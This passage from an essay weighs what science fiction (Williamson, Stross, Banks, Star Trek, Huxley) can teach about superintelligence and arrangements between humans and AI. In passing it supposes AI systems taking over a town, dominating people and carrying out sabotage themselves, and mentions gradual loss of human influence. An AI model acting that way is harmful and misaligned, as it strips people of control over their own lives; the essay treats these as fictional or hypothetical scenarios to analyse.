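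Writers also need disasters that happen within their characters' lifetimes. A gamma-ray burst suits a novel much better than the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and Williamson's humanoids take over a town within weeks. Slow dependence may be the greater danger to a real domain, and these stories do little to prepare anyone for it.

Stories also need their human characters to matter. Kirk defeats a computer by arguing with it, and Stross's Eschaton needs a human engineer to save its plans. A superintelligence would presumably win the argument and carry out the sabotage itself. Authors who take the gap in intelligence seriously usually keep the superior mind out of sight, as Stross does, or let it run the plot without the humans, as Banks does in *Excession*.

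Sometimes the arrangement exists to serve the plot. Stross has said he wanted human colonies all over the galaxy and ships that travel faster than light, which according to physics would also allow time travel. The Eschaton, a superintelligence that scattered people and banned time machines, solved both problems. The Festival came from a conversation in a pub, where a friend suggested Edinburgh's arts festival as the model for an incomprehensible invasion. Neither is a prediction, so the Eschaton is not a reason to expect a superintelligence to care about only one thing.

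### What a story can test

Fiction can show whether an arrangement is coherent. Someone drafting a proposal can simply write "no interference", but a scriptwriter has to decide whether the doctor may treat the dying child. After several hundred episodes of Star Trek, it is fairly clear that the Prime Directive needs a written exception for natural disasters and a judge other than the captain. Stross gave up the Eschaton's universe after a second novel because he thought that mistakes in it, which an essayist might not have noticed, had left the setting broken.

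Stories can also suggest how life under an arrangement would feel, which arguments do poorly. Underhill's pretence of happiness conveys domination more quickly than Pettit's definition does. Banks told Roberts that stories and games are "rehearsals for life", and the four days in *Diaspora* could be a useful rehearsal for people who might one day have to vote on a guarantee.

A story is not evidence that an arrangement is likely, because the author decides what the machines want and can make them generous. Asked how far his writing endorsed the Culture's point of view, Banks answered "Probably too much", and his Minds are kind because he was on their side. In his essay he assumed that an AI would be bored by filling the universe with copies of itself, and asked "where is the fun in that?" A superintelligence that enjoyed variety might value the Earth for it, but one that didn't would not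 be bored, and nobody knows which kind people would build. Banks began the version of the essay posted online in August 1994 by reminding readers that the Culture is only a story. Stross was blunter in a 2023 remark that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. He wrote that science fiction authors are "not futurists" but "entertainers", and complained that rich men had mistaken dystopian novels for plans.

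Even the feelings described in these stories are guesses. Huxley had never been to New Mexico when he wrote *Brave New World*. He told an interviewer many years later that he had read Smithsonian reports about the place and done his best to imagine it. The Pueblo peoples whose ceremonies he borrowed knew much more than he did about living on a reservation.
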